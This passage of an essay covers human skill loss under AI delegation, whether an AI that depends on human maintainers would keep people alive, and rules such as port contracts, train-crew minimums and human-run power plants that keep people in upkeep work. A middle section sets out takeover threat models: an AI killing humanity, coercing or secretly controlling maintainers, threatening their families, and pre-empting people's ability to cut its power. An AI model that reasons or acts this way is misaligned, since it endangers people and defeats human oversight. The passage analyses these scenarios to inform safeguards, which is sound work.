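Unlike doctors and pilots, who already have skills to lose, students who hand over their practice may never acquire the skill at all. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with a randomised trial in school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

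Some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a tutor version with instructions meant to protect learning. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that while students had the AI, those with the ordinary version did 48% better than those without AI, and those with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The tutor caused almost no such harm. The effect on learning therefore depends a good deal on whether the machine gives the answer or helps the learner find it.

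Students who used AI also thought they had learned more than they had, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. An apprentice who overestimated their skill in the same way might not find out until a machine broke down. The trial covered only a few hours of one subject at one school, so while it shows how a skill can fail to form, it doesn't show what years of such training would do.

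### From the cockpit to the server room

None of these experiments included technicians, so applying the results to maintenance takes some guesswork. Pilots are probably the best guide, because a technician's job, like a pilot's, combines manual work with diagnosing faults. Casner and colleagues cite an older experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures got significantly worse.

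If technicians are similar, someone who has not replaced a pump for five years could probably still do it, but might struggle to find out why the new one keeps failing. In the arrangement that Cotra and Lee discuss, an AI tells people what to do through an earpiece. Workers would therefore practise the manual tasks they could probably still do without practice, but not the diagnosis they might struggle with. They would look competent at work, so an observer would not notice this weakness until the earpieces stopped working.

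### A model of skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to predict when people lose a skill altogether. The two main quantities in their model are human capability (H) and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (D), both between 0 and 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives how fast people's capability changes. People learn from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something (H) and still have something to learn (1 − H). The small number ε lets them start from nothing, and the term βHD describes forgetting. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate (the term with δ). α, β and γ set the speed of learning, forgetting and delegating.

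With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01), a person with a capability of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.007 per step from practice and loses 0.002 by forgetting. If they delegate half, the gain drops to 0.004 and the loss rises to 0.012. The gain and loss are equal when they delegate about a quarter. If they delegate more than that, they get worse, the AI's advantage grows, and they delegate still more.

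For any K below 1, the system has two stable states. Either people are fully capable and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or they delegate everything and can do nothing (H = 0, D = 1). There is a tipping point between these states, where a small push in either direction determines which one the system reaches.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability, K, to find out how good the AI must be to cause a collapse. The people's average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The drop was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Using exam and coding benchmarks, they estimated K at 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.94 to 0.96 for several later models, so on this measure AI passed the threshold some time ago.

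### How far to trust the threshold

The 0.85 threshold comes from simulations in which people start with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work, so an AI much above 0.8 is better than most of them from the start. The equations alone don't produce this threshold, since in them the fully capable state stays stable until K reaches 1. In another calculation, described in the supplement, people who start at 0.95 and delegate 2% stay close to full capability for every K below 1. The lesson might be that people should become good at a job before they get a machine that does it. Park and colleagues call 0.85 a hypothesis that follows from the model, and it is not a general safety limit for AI.

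They set the one forgetting rate in each field from a single measurement, so the fit is bound to be perfect. For colonoscopy, they attribute the whole drop in Poland to forgetting and leave out learning, although the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

Park and colleagues use a 38% failure rate for pilots and cite *Thoughts in Flight*, which doesn't contain that figure. It seems to come from the other simulator experiment, in which six of 16 pilots missed the heading. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once have passed, but nobody had tested that.

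The broadest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. With only three adjustable numbers, the model fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 well (R² = 0.946). But delegation is measured as the share of people using the internet, not the share using AI, and the last scores date from before students had much access to chatbots. Changes in schools and immigration, as well as the pandemic, could also have affected scores over those years. The test took internet use as given in the first equation and didn't use the second, so it provides no evidence about the feedback that produces the collapse.

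### Whether lost skills come back

Park and colleagues write that dependence is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation gives a much shorter time. Its ε term means that people who have no capability (H = 0) begin to learn again once they stop delegating (D = 0). The main text lists H = 0, D = 0 as a fixed point, a state in which nothing changes, but they concede in the supplement that it isn't one.

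Learning also speeds up as people improve. With the standard values, the first equation gives about 92 steps for people to go from no capability to half of full capability. Under full delegation, capability falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in about the same time. Park and colleagues give a recovery time of about 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. The larger number equals 1/(αε), the time people would need to relearn everything if they never learned faster than at the start. Even if ε were a hundred times smaller, the equation would give only about 184 steps.

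In the model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating to an AI that does the job better. They could relearn the skill if they stopped. A real waterworks would face harder obstacles that the model leaves out. The training college may have closed, the firm that made the hand valves may have gone bankrupt, and the town would still need water during the 92 steps of relearning.

Park and colleagues also claim that people would keep most of their capability if they had to do 20% of tasks without AI. Their simulations at K = 0.9 don't support this. The last column compares the result with the starting capability of 0.8.

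| Required practice | Final capability | Share of starting capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 66% |

In this simulation, people who practise on 20% of tasks still lose most of their original capability, though they end up with 92% more than they would have had without practice. To keep half, they would need to practise on about 30% of tasks. The figure for real technicians could be much lower or higher, since it depends on how fast they learn and forget.

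### Checking what the machines have done

People who have handed over the work may still have to check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the scarcest kind of human work. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. The first popular AI products were chatbots and image generators partly because people can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds. Judging a plan for maintaining a power station over twenty years takes far longer.

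Firms may find it profitable to skip checking a machine's work. Suppose an AI writes maintenance schedules for pumps, and an engineer's check costs $30. One schedule in 50 contains a mistake, which costs the firm $500 and its customers $2,000. On average, a check saves the firm $10 and its customers $40. The firm therefore loses $20 by checking, although it and its customers together would gain $20. A firm that checks also has higher costs than competitors that don't.

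Another AI could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same mistakes. If an AI makes a mistake in 1% of jobs and a second AI misses one mistake in 20, only 0.05% of jobs end up with an undetected mistake, provided the two AIs' errors are unrelated. If the second AI can't detect half of the first one's mistakes, the share rises to about 0.5%, ten times as high.

Much of upkeep is easier to check than this. After a repair, anyone can see whether the pump moves water, and a pressure gauge doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The expensive checks are for faults that show up late, such as a weld that will crack in five years. Human checkers are likely to remain valuable for those if they stay good at finding them, but the pilots in the simulator were checkers too, and their minds wandered when the automation was working well.

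### How automating junior jobs removes future experts

Experienced checkers were once beginners who did routine work. When AI takes over that work, firms have less reason to hire beginners. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm saves money by not training anyone, especially if it can hire experienced people from its competitors, but if all firms do this, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire.

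The loss of expertise is hard to notice because it is delayed. Suppose an industry has 1,000 experts, each works as an expert for 30 years, and a beginner takes ten years to become one. About 33 experts retire each year and 33 trainees replace them. If firms then stop hiring trainees, the number of experts stays about the same for ten years, because the trainees already hired continue to replace those who retire.

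| Years after hiring stops | Experts | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,000 | Earlier trainees still replace those who retire |
| 15 | 833 | Firms notice the shortage and hire trainees again |
| 25 | 500 | The new trainees become experts |

For the first ten years, the firms seem to have saved money without any drawback. By the time new experts arrive, half of the old ones have gone, so fewer remain to teach.

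Data centres are already short of experienced people and may be especially exposed to this problem. If robots take over cable swaps and other simple repairs, people will be left with the difficult ones, and newcomers will have no easy repairs to start on.

Experts can speed this up by turning their knowledge into training data. Each expert gains by selling this knowledge, since someone else will sell it if they don't, but together they train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". When only a few people understand some piece of upkeep, such as the settings of one machine in a chip factory, recording what they know would also protect everyone against losing it. The company could use the same recording to train a robot or an apprentice.

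Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to make practice easier to get, by letting beginners train on simulated problems. The results from the tutor version of GPT-4 and the Polish trainees partly support this. A technician could diagnose a hundred simulated cooling failures in a month, more than most would meet in a career. But the simulator would have to include failures that nobody expected. Otherwise the training might not help technicians, just as practice with puzzling instruments didn't help the pilots.

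### The case that this is ordinary specialisation

Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, mend a boiler or shoe a horse, and few of them mind. They depend on people who do these things better and use the time for something else. Depending on a machine may be no different. In a combined analysis of 20 colonoscopy trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors' detection rate falls by 6 points whenever the AI is off, patients still gain on average as long as it works in more than about 43% of examinations.

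That calculation depends on the 8.1-point figure being accurate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors working without AI may already have become less attentive from using it on other days. In Budzyń and colleagues' own data, doctors using AI found less than the same doctors had found before they began using it. If that were generally true, relying on AI would do harm even if it never broke down.

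Park and colleagues test the argument for specialisation with a two-skill version of their model. In this version, people who hand one skill to AI and put all the time they save into the other end up with slightly higher total capability than before. This works only while the AI is poor at the second skill. Once it is good at both, people lose both skills. For example, a bookkeeper who becomes an electrician benefits from specialising only until robots can do wiring.

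A person who can't mend a boiler can call someone who can, but everyone who could run the waterworks by hand has retired. If every other town bought the same computer, those towns have no operators to lend, and a fault in the shared software could stop all the plants on the same day.

Reliable machines don't solve this and may make it worse, since people get less practice when nothing goes wrong. In Park and colleagues' simulation at K = 0.9, people ended with a capability of 0.127 when the AI never failed and 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Few towns, however, would accept a water supply that failed that often.

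Even rare failures do great damage if repairs are slow. If a town's water system fails once in 30 years and someone repairs it in a day, it is available more than 99.99% of the time. If people first have to spend ten years relearning how to repair it, availability drops to 75%, and the town won't survive in its present form after the first failure.

Machines that could do all their own repairs would remove this danger, as long as their repair system never failed in a way that only people could fix. Forster's Mending Apparatus was supposed to be such a machine. Until people can rely on one, they need a few human repairers. A town of 10,000 might manage with five people who have recently run the waterworks by hand.

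## Whether an AI that needs people has reason to keep them

A town can survive the failure of its machines if a few people can still do the work by hand. AI systems have no such backup yet, because nobody else could do the repairs if their maintainers disappeared. An AI with goals that would take many years to achieve would therefore have a reason to keep its maintainers alive even if it cared nothing about them, though that reason may cover only some people and may not last.

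### Killing everyone too early

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that people could lose this way without the AI winning. An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would probably soon stop working too, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make new chips.

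An AI that got rid of people might hope to learn the missing skills afterwards. AI Impacts accepts that it could succeed, but points out that it would be risking its whole future on abilities it had never tested. Even perfectly dexterous robots would not remove the risk, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. The risk also grows with the number of trades the AI would have to learn. Globaia's map of the physical supply chain has 109 stages. If an AI had a 99% chance of running each one properly, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a one in three chance of running them all. It could try again after a failure, but only while it still had power.

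A careful AI would practise doing without people before it tried to become independent. It might only have to wait, because companies are already paying for that practice. Samsung wants chip factories without workers by 2030, and Meta is testing robot technicians in its data centres. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making its own chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But people can already see these companies' projects, and most regard them as good business.

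An AI might also force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts expects this to be hard, because the AI would need people all over the world, with different loyalties, and couldn't pick only the easiest to win over. But most maintainers already work for wages without asking who ultimately benefits. An AI that controlled a company through its managers or software would need to persuade the technicians only if they found out it was in control.

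Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, and AI Impacts is unsure that advanced AI would have them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. Still, some people kill others and then themselves, so AI Impacts doesn't rule out that an AI could do the same.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), disagreed about which AI to worry about. One thought that any AI able to kill everyone at once could also foresee the problem and would already have made itself independent. Another worried about a much weaker system that seized computers, communications and power without thinking ahead. It might do terrible damage and then find that nobody was left to make repairs.

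Both readers are partly right. The need for upkeep deters an AI from getting rid of people only if it plans well and still needs them for maintenance. A third reader expected that an AI could become independent with the fewest resources by keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

### What an AI would lose by removing people

A small model of two populations shows how the reason to keep people changes as machines improve. Let M be the number of machines and H the number of people, measured so that today's population is 1. Without people, machines multiply at a rate r, which is negative if they wear out faster than they can replace themselves. People's help adds b for each unit of people, and K sets how many machines the available land and energy can support:

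Growth rate of machines = r + bH − M/K

The number of machines settles where growth stops:

M = K(r + bH)

If this is negative, the machines die out. The table uses K = 10, b = 0.3 and H = 1.

| Machines' own growth rate (r) | Machines with people | Machines without people | Share lost by removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 9 | 25% |

AI Impacts describes the case in the first row. If the rates are yearly, the number of machines would halve about three years after people disappeared and fall to a tenth of the original after about 14 years. An AI might learn the missing skills in that time, but a real power grid could fail within days and stop everything at once.

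In the second row the machines are self-sufficient, so they would not die out without people. But the AI would still lose three-quarters of its machines if it removed people, so it still has a reason to keep them. As r rises further, the loss stays at three machines but becomes a smaller share of the total.

An AI's reason to keep people would disappear if b fell to zero, but it can disappear sooner, because people use land and energy that could support machines. Suppose each unit of people reduces machine growth by 0.1. With r = 0.1 and b = 0.3, there would be 3 machines with people and 1 without. If robots took over most upkeep and b fell to 0.05, there would be 0.5 machines with people and still 1 without. The AI would then have more machines without people, even though they were still doing useful repairs. This resembles Cotra's supremacy threshold, which Planned Obsolescence describes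 as the point where people are no longer worth the overhead or the cost of their food.

The model also assumes that everyone is equally helpful, which greatly overstates how much most people would help. If 1% of people did all the upkeep, an AI with r = 0.1 would have 3 machines by keeping everyone and almost 4 by keeping only that 1%. The AI would have reason to keep more people than the maintainers, who need farmers, doctors and someone to train their successors, but this reasoning doesn't justify keeping all eight billion.

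### When people cost more than they add

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together, expect people's help to become worthless to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, argues that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything done. Its examples are chess and medicine, where doctors working with AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. If the superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design different AI minds. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people start with an outcome they want, such as AI keeping them around, and then look for reasons an AI might want it.

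That suspicion is justified for much of the optimism about mutual need, but the chess example is a poor guide to whether a machine needs people to maintain it. A chess program can beat every human player and still depend on a technician to replace its computer's cooling fan. According to The Spectator, the book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. The disagreement with AI Impacts is therefore smaller than it seems, and is mostly about what happens after that.

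In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the objection that people don't kill all their cows. He replies that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same materials into something they like better, and that the number of cows might collapse once labs can grow good meat. A capable enough AI could likewise replace people with better trading partners. People would also pose a danger that cows don't, since they could build a rival superintelligence.

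Keeping people alive might still take very few resources. A commenter on *What about the horses* puts a person's minimum needs at about 100 watts. For eight billion people that comes to 800 gigawatts, the capacity of roughly 670 data centres the size of the one in Abilene, Texas. For 50 million maintainers it is 5 gigawatts, about four such data centres. Growing the food takes land and much more energy than the food contains, so the true requirement is higher, but an AI that needed the maintainers could easily meet it.

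The cost of keeping people who don't maintain the machines would be harder to justify by their work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky on the European settlement of America. Trade with Native Americans could benefit both sides, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, guesses that killing people would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, because nearly all the resources it could eventually use are in space. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on animals, strangers and gods they don't believe in. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. Soares thinks making an AI care slightly, in a way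 that keeps people alive, is almost as hard as making it care properly.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. His main worries are wars between AI systems and weak AI systems that kill people because they have no other way to control them. An AI's need for human upkeep would protect people most in these cases. An AI in a close fight gains the most from killing people who get in its way, but if it is still weak, it probably can't repair its own power stations. It would have to be selective about whom it killed, so grid engineers would be safer than soldiers.

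### Holding power while people do the repairs

An AI has to be self-sufficient before it kills the last person, but it could take control earlier. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep secure control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They might then become self-sufficient by manipulating or forcing people into building what the systems lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

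The period in which this could happen may be long. Like Lee, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct people in physical jobs before robots can run factories alone, because directing people takes only cognitive ability.

The number of people the AI needs affects how easily it could keep control. In the debate with Cotra, Lee doubts that the number could fall to a few thousand. Cotra explains that if it did, a small group of defectors or coerced people could keep the AI running against everyone else's wishes.

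Tens of millions of maintainers would be much harder for an AI to control than a thousand. They would live in many countries, and some would refuse to work or quietly do the job badly. If their number fell to a thousand, each would matter more to the AI, but it could also watch them individually and threaten their families instead of paying them.

### Being kept, being well treated and being free

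Butler's comfortable citizens expected kind treatment from machines that depended on them. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents the writer Gregory Stock's similarly relaxed view that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are incredibly useful. Even if he is right, usefulness only explains why an AI would keep people, not why it would treat them well. Some ants guard aphids from predators and feed on the sugary liquid they produce, but also bite off the aphids' wings to stop them leaving. Plantation owners in the American South depended almost completely on the people they enslaved.

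Dependence gives an AI some reason to treat maintainers well if they work better when treated well. The AI can't easily force a technician to mention that a pump sounds wrong, because only the technician knows what they heard, and a tired or resentful technician might say nothing. This protection is much weaker for people who follow instructions given through an earpiece, because the AI can check whether they obeyed.

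Freedom is even less secure, because people who are free can leave. The more an AI depends on its maintainers, the more it loses if they leave, and the more reason it has to stop them. The Korean court that kept some Samsung employees at their posts during a strike had a similar reason, though it acted under a law that voters could change. Wages protect people only where an employer can't force them to work. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes a similar argument about trade, saying that if people could do something more cheaply than a superintelligence, it could probably force them to do it.

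An AI that needs people could keep them alive and reasonably fed without letting them leave. To be free, they would need either a way to make the AI worse off if it treated them badly, or an AI that cared about their freedom.

### Chakraborty's model of governed mutualism

Chakraborty tries to work out when "conditional mutualism under governance" would be stable, with people and AI systems both doing well and neither able to dominate. The model tracks physical security, trust and social acceptance for both groups, and how far the AI systems have developed.

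The equations for all of these have the same form. For a single quantity x, such as an AI system's level of development, they reduce to:

Change in x = outside support − (self-limitation + governance + conflict penalty − mutual help) × x − νx³

The last term, in which ν is positive, keeps x from growing without limit. Chakraborty proves that if the expression in brackets is positive, the system has a single resting point and returns to it from any starting position. (In the full model the expression is a matrix, and the equivalent condition is that it is positive definite.) More governance makes the expression larger, which makes this stability easier to achieve.

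This result comes almost entirely from how the model defines governance. A positive bracket pulls x back toward its resting point whenever x moves away, and Chakraborty includes governance in the bracket as a term that strengthens this pull. Any other quantity, such as rust, would have the same effect if it entered the model through the same term.

The signs in the bracket are also surprising for a theory of mutualism, because mutual help makes the condition that guarantees stability harder to meet, while a larger conflict penalty makes it easier. A brake also lowers the level at which x settles. For example, with outside support of 0.1, self-limitation of 0.1, mutual help of 0.3 and no conflict penalty, x settles at 1 when governance is 0.3 but at only 0.33 when governance is 0.5, if we ignore the small last term.

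Two other assumptions matter even more. First, people and AI systems all move in whatever direction most raises one shared score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and development and falls with conflict. This excludes the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, an AI that could gain by making people worse off. Second, Chakraborty calls any resting point a "coexistence equilibrium". If outside support were zero, everything could settle at zero, including people's security, and that would still qualify as stable coexistence under the theorem.

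The simulations use simpler equations that do allow one side to dominate. Chakraborty ran them from a grid of 1,225 starting points with different levels of AI development and governance. The system reached coexistence from 52.5% of these, AI domination from 40.5%, and a state of small benefits from 7%. If the theorem's guarantee had applied, every start would have led to the same outcome. The percentages depend on the chosen grid, so they aren't probabilities. Starting with more advanced AI usually led to AI domination, even when governance also started high.

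The model supports the idea that institutions might work better if people set them up before AI becomes very capable. It doesn't establish what those institutions could do to an AI that didn't want to cooperate.

### How partners in nature keep each other honest

Chakraborty points to *partner choice* and *sanctions* as two things that help sustain mutualism in nature. Partner choice means leaving a bad partner for a better one. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but they sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus. A larger fish that can reach several cleaners can leave one that cheats and go to another.

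People can do the same while AI companies compete. A hospital that distrusts one company's system can buy another's. This stops working if every system has the same fault or if the systems cooperate with one another. AI systems can choose their partners too, and the many applicants on RentAHuman suggest they would have plenty of choice for simple jobs.

Buyers also have to be able to detect machines that make too few goods. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how it divides its output between the two. Small errors in copying the software produce some machines that make too many machines and too few goods. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for these machines, and the faulty software dies out. If buyers can judge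 machines only by imperfect measurements of their performance, then in the only stable outcome machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

This happens even when the measurements are very good, because buyers penalize small faults too lightly. In a made-up example, a machine puts an extra 10% of its output into copies of itself. Buyers have a 10% chance of noticing and then pay 10% less, so the expected penalty is 1%. If the machine diverts only 1%, buyers have a 1% chance of noticing and then pay 1% less, so the expected penalty is 0.01%. The advantage is ten times smaller but the penalty is a hundred times smaller, so slightly faulty machines spread, and later ones can become worse by small steps.

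Ely and Szentes's result is a warning about relying on prices alone. The model leaves out recalls and bans of faulty machines, and a stable outcome may take a very long time to arrive. But people in the model can lose everything to machines that are good at getting copied, even if those machines are neither hostile nor intelligent.

Sanctions punish a partner without ending the relationship. Soybeans house bacteria in small lumps on their roots and feed them sugar in return for nitrogen. If the bacteria in one lump stop supplying nitrogen, the plant cuts that lump's oxygen supply. When wasps lay eggs in a fig without bringing pollen, some fig trees drop the fig, and the larvae die. In both cases the punishment harms the partner that cheated and does very little harm to the plant.

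Maintainers could refuse repairs, and grid operators could cut the power. Refusing repairs would work only while the AI needed them, but cutting the power could work even after that if people still controlled the switch. Either might hurt people more than the AI. A soybean can starve the bacteria in one root nodule and keep feeding the rest, but a country that shut down its grid to stop an AI would also cut power to its hospitals and water pumps. Unlike the bacteria, an AI could also see the threat coming and try to remove it.

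People would therefore need to be able to switch off one AI system while keeping the services they depend on, either by using a separate system or by doing the work themselves. For example, a town that still has people who can run its services by hand can switch off a computer that isn't working as it should without losing those services.

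## Rules that would keep people in the upkeep role

A town that wants to be able to switch off its waterworks computer has to keep paying people who can run the pumps by hand. Once the computer can run and repair everything, the owner has little commercial reason to employ them. People would then stay involved in upkeep only if a law or contract required it, and somebody would have to pay for it.

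Ports, railways and airlines already have rules of this kind. Their results are the best available guide to what such rules can preserve, although none was a response to self-sufficient AI.

### Reserved work at the ports

USMX's *Master Contract*, which employers at the US East and Gulf Coast ports signed with the International Longshoremen's Association in March 2025, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines full automation as "devoid of human interaction". This would protect very little by itself, since a terminal might avoid the ban by having one person press a start button. The contract therefore also bans remote control of the cranes that unload ships. It allows remote control of new stacking cranes, but a person must control the container's movements, and each crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving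 ships and lorries at the same time.

The contract also reserves repair work for union workers. A shipping company may sell its chassis, the wheeled frames on which lorries pull containers, only to a buyer who agrees to keep the same union workers on repairs until the contract ends. The buyer must impose the same condition on any later buyer. When equipment is repaired under warranty, a union mechanic must be present and receive the documentation, which could preserve some skill as well as a job.

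According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the employers also agreed to add one job for every semi-automated crane. In New Jersey, the people in these jobs will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. But the deal doesn't stop automation. A semi-automated terminal still needs less human labour than an ordinary one, and the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

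Port staffing rules mainly preserve jobs and pay. The posts they require cost employers money and don't necessarily make anyone safer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and others in the industry, and a few said that staffing requirements reduce the savings from automation. One operator had seen two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes, and none in the months since.

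Port employers may also have found these rules fairly easy to accept because they weren't sure they wanted the automation. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found that terminal operators, as well as unions, had significant doubts about the efficiency of port automation. A few operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be nearly worn out. A data centre operator who loses money every hour that a technician is missing would probably fight much harder against a similar ban.

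### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) made two the minimum for most trains, and in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical problems.

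The FRA defends the rule on safety grounds. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded and killed 47 people. Later that year, a larger crew in North Dakota kept an oil fire from getting out of control. In 2019, however, the FRA had decided against a rule because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. Another court threw out that decision. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* reports that one of the three judges in the 2026 case still thought the evidence too weak to justify a minimum crew size.

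Accident records can't easily show whether a one-person crew is enough, because disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster would happen every 50 years on average with two-person crews and every 25 years with one-person crews. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 82% with two-person crews and 67% with one-person crews, so a clean decade would be weak evidence that one person was enough. Anyone trying to prove that a power station needs human operators would have the same difficulty.

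The rule also allows exceptions. Small railways may keep one-person operations they had already established, and other railways can apply to start them. The FRA grants these applications if it finds a one-person crew "as safe or safer than" a crew of two, so the rule will stop protecting conductors if software becomes better than they are at noticing errors. That is reasonable for a safety rule, but it means safety can't permanently justify a human role. The port contract has no such test, so it can protect a job even where a machine would be safer.

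The rule's effect on skill is uncertain. It keeps someone on board whose job includes dealing with breakdowns, but requiring that person to be there doesn't ensure they can still do the job. Certification protects skill more directly. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* reports that members of Congress were trying in 2026 to save the certification rules for dispatchers and signal workers.

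The crew rule may not last either. FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that the largest railways have asked the Trump administration to repeal it. A bill introduced in September 2025 would also repeal it, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). Curley's *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (2026) reports that industry groups asked the full appeals court a year later to rehear the case.

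### Human hands on the power supply

A government could reserve one essential part of the AI production stack for people instead of reserving all upkeep. It might require people to run power stations or carry out one stage of chipmaking. If machines could not complete that part without people, they could not become self-sufficient, even if they did everything else. US nuclear rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, though for safety rather than to keep machines dependent on people.

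Electricity is probably the better choice, because Patel estimates that power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost. If human operation made electricity 10% more expensive, the data centre would cost about 0.7% more. Other customers would pay more too, but they would also have people nearby who could cut the power to a data centre. The rule would have to cover private power plants, or AI companies would build their own to avoid it.

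A rule that reserves upkeep for people limits what companies install without limiting what AI can do. If an AI already knew how to run a turbine and could send robots from the factory next door, the rule would not keep it dependent on people after they had lost control. To do that, the rule would also have to keep suitable robots and remote controls out of the power station.

People could also keep the job in name only. An operator who approves everything an AI recommends satisfies a rule requiring human approval, but may no longer understand the plant. Inspectors could test this by disconnecting the AI for a shift to see whether the staff can run the plant without it, provided that a failure wouldn't cause serious harm, such as a citywide blackout.

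### Practice without the machine

Airlines have something close to this test. In 2013 US regulators advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Since March 2019 they have also required simulator training in flying by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. Several of these exercises match weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found in the Boeing 747 pilots they studied.

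The requirement is meant to protect skill and safety, and it creates no extra jobs for pilots. It is hard to say how much skill it has preserved. The 747 experiment suggested that a requirement can fail even if everyone complies, because an exercise that pilots expect may not prepare them for a surprise fault. Inspectors would need to vary the faults and keep them secret.

For work in general, Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of tasks without AI. They write that this would preserve most of human capability, but they measure the 92% gain they report against a simulation without the rule, not against people's starting capability. A single percentage for every trade also makes little sense. Their rough estimates imply that doctors lose the ability to find polyps about 40 times as fast as pilots lose their skills. A practice rule should be based on how quickly people get worse at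 each job.

Practice costs much less than keeping people in full-time posts. If five people in a town of 10,000 each spend one day a month running the waterworks by hand, at $300 a day, the town pays $18,000 a year, or $1.80 per resident. Five full-time operators at $60,000 each would cost $30 per resident. The town might also have to accept worse water on practice days or pay for a simulator. If the rule fails, it will most likely be because managers keep postponing practice when the computer is working well and they don't want to disturb it.

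### Taxing machines and slowing them down

Dockworkers have also had experience with something like a robot tax. When containers began to replace loose cargo, fewer people could load a ship. In 1960 arbitrators in New York set a charge on containers that people outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The award, which USMX still prints with the contract, made the charge depend on how far the ship had changed over to containers:

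| Type of ship | Charge per ton |
|---|---|
| Conventional | $0.35 |
| Partly converted | $0.70 |
| Mostly fitted for containers | $1.00 |

After a year, either side could ask for a different rate if containers were affecting employment more or less than expected. A government could tax automated upkeep in the same way, with a higher rate for data centres that used fewer people. The container charge did not stop containers from taking over and did little to preserve dock work, but it compensated dockworkers for the work they lost, and they still receive payments from it.

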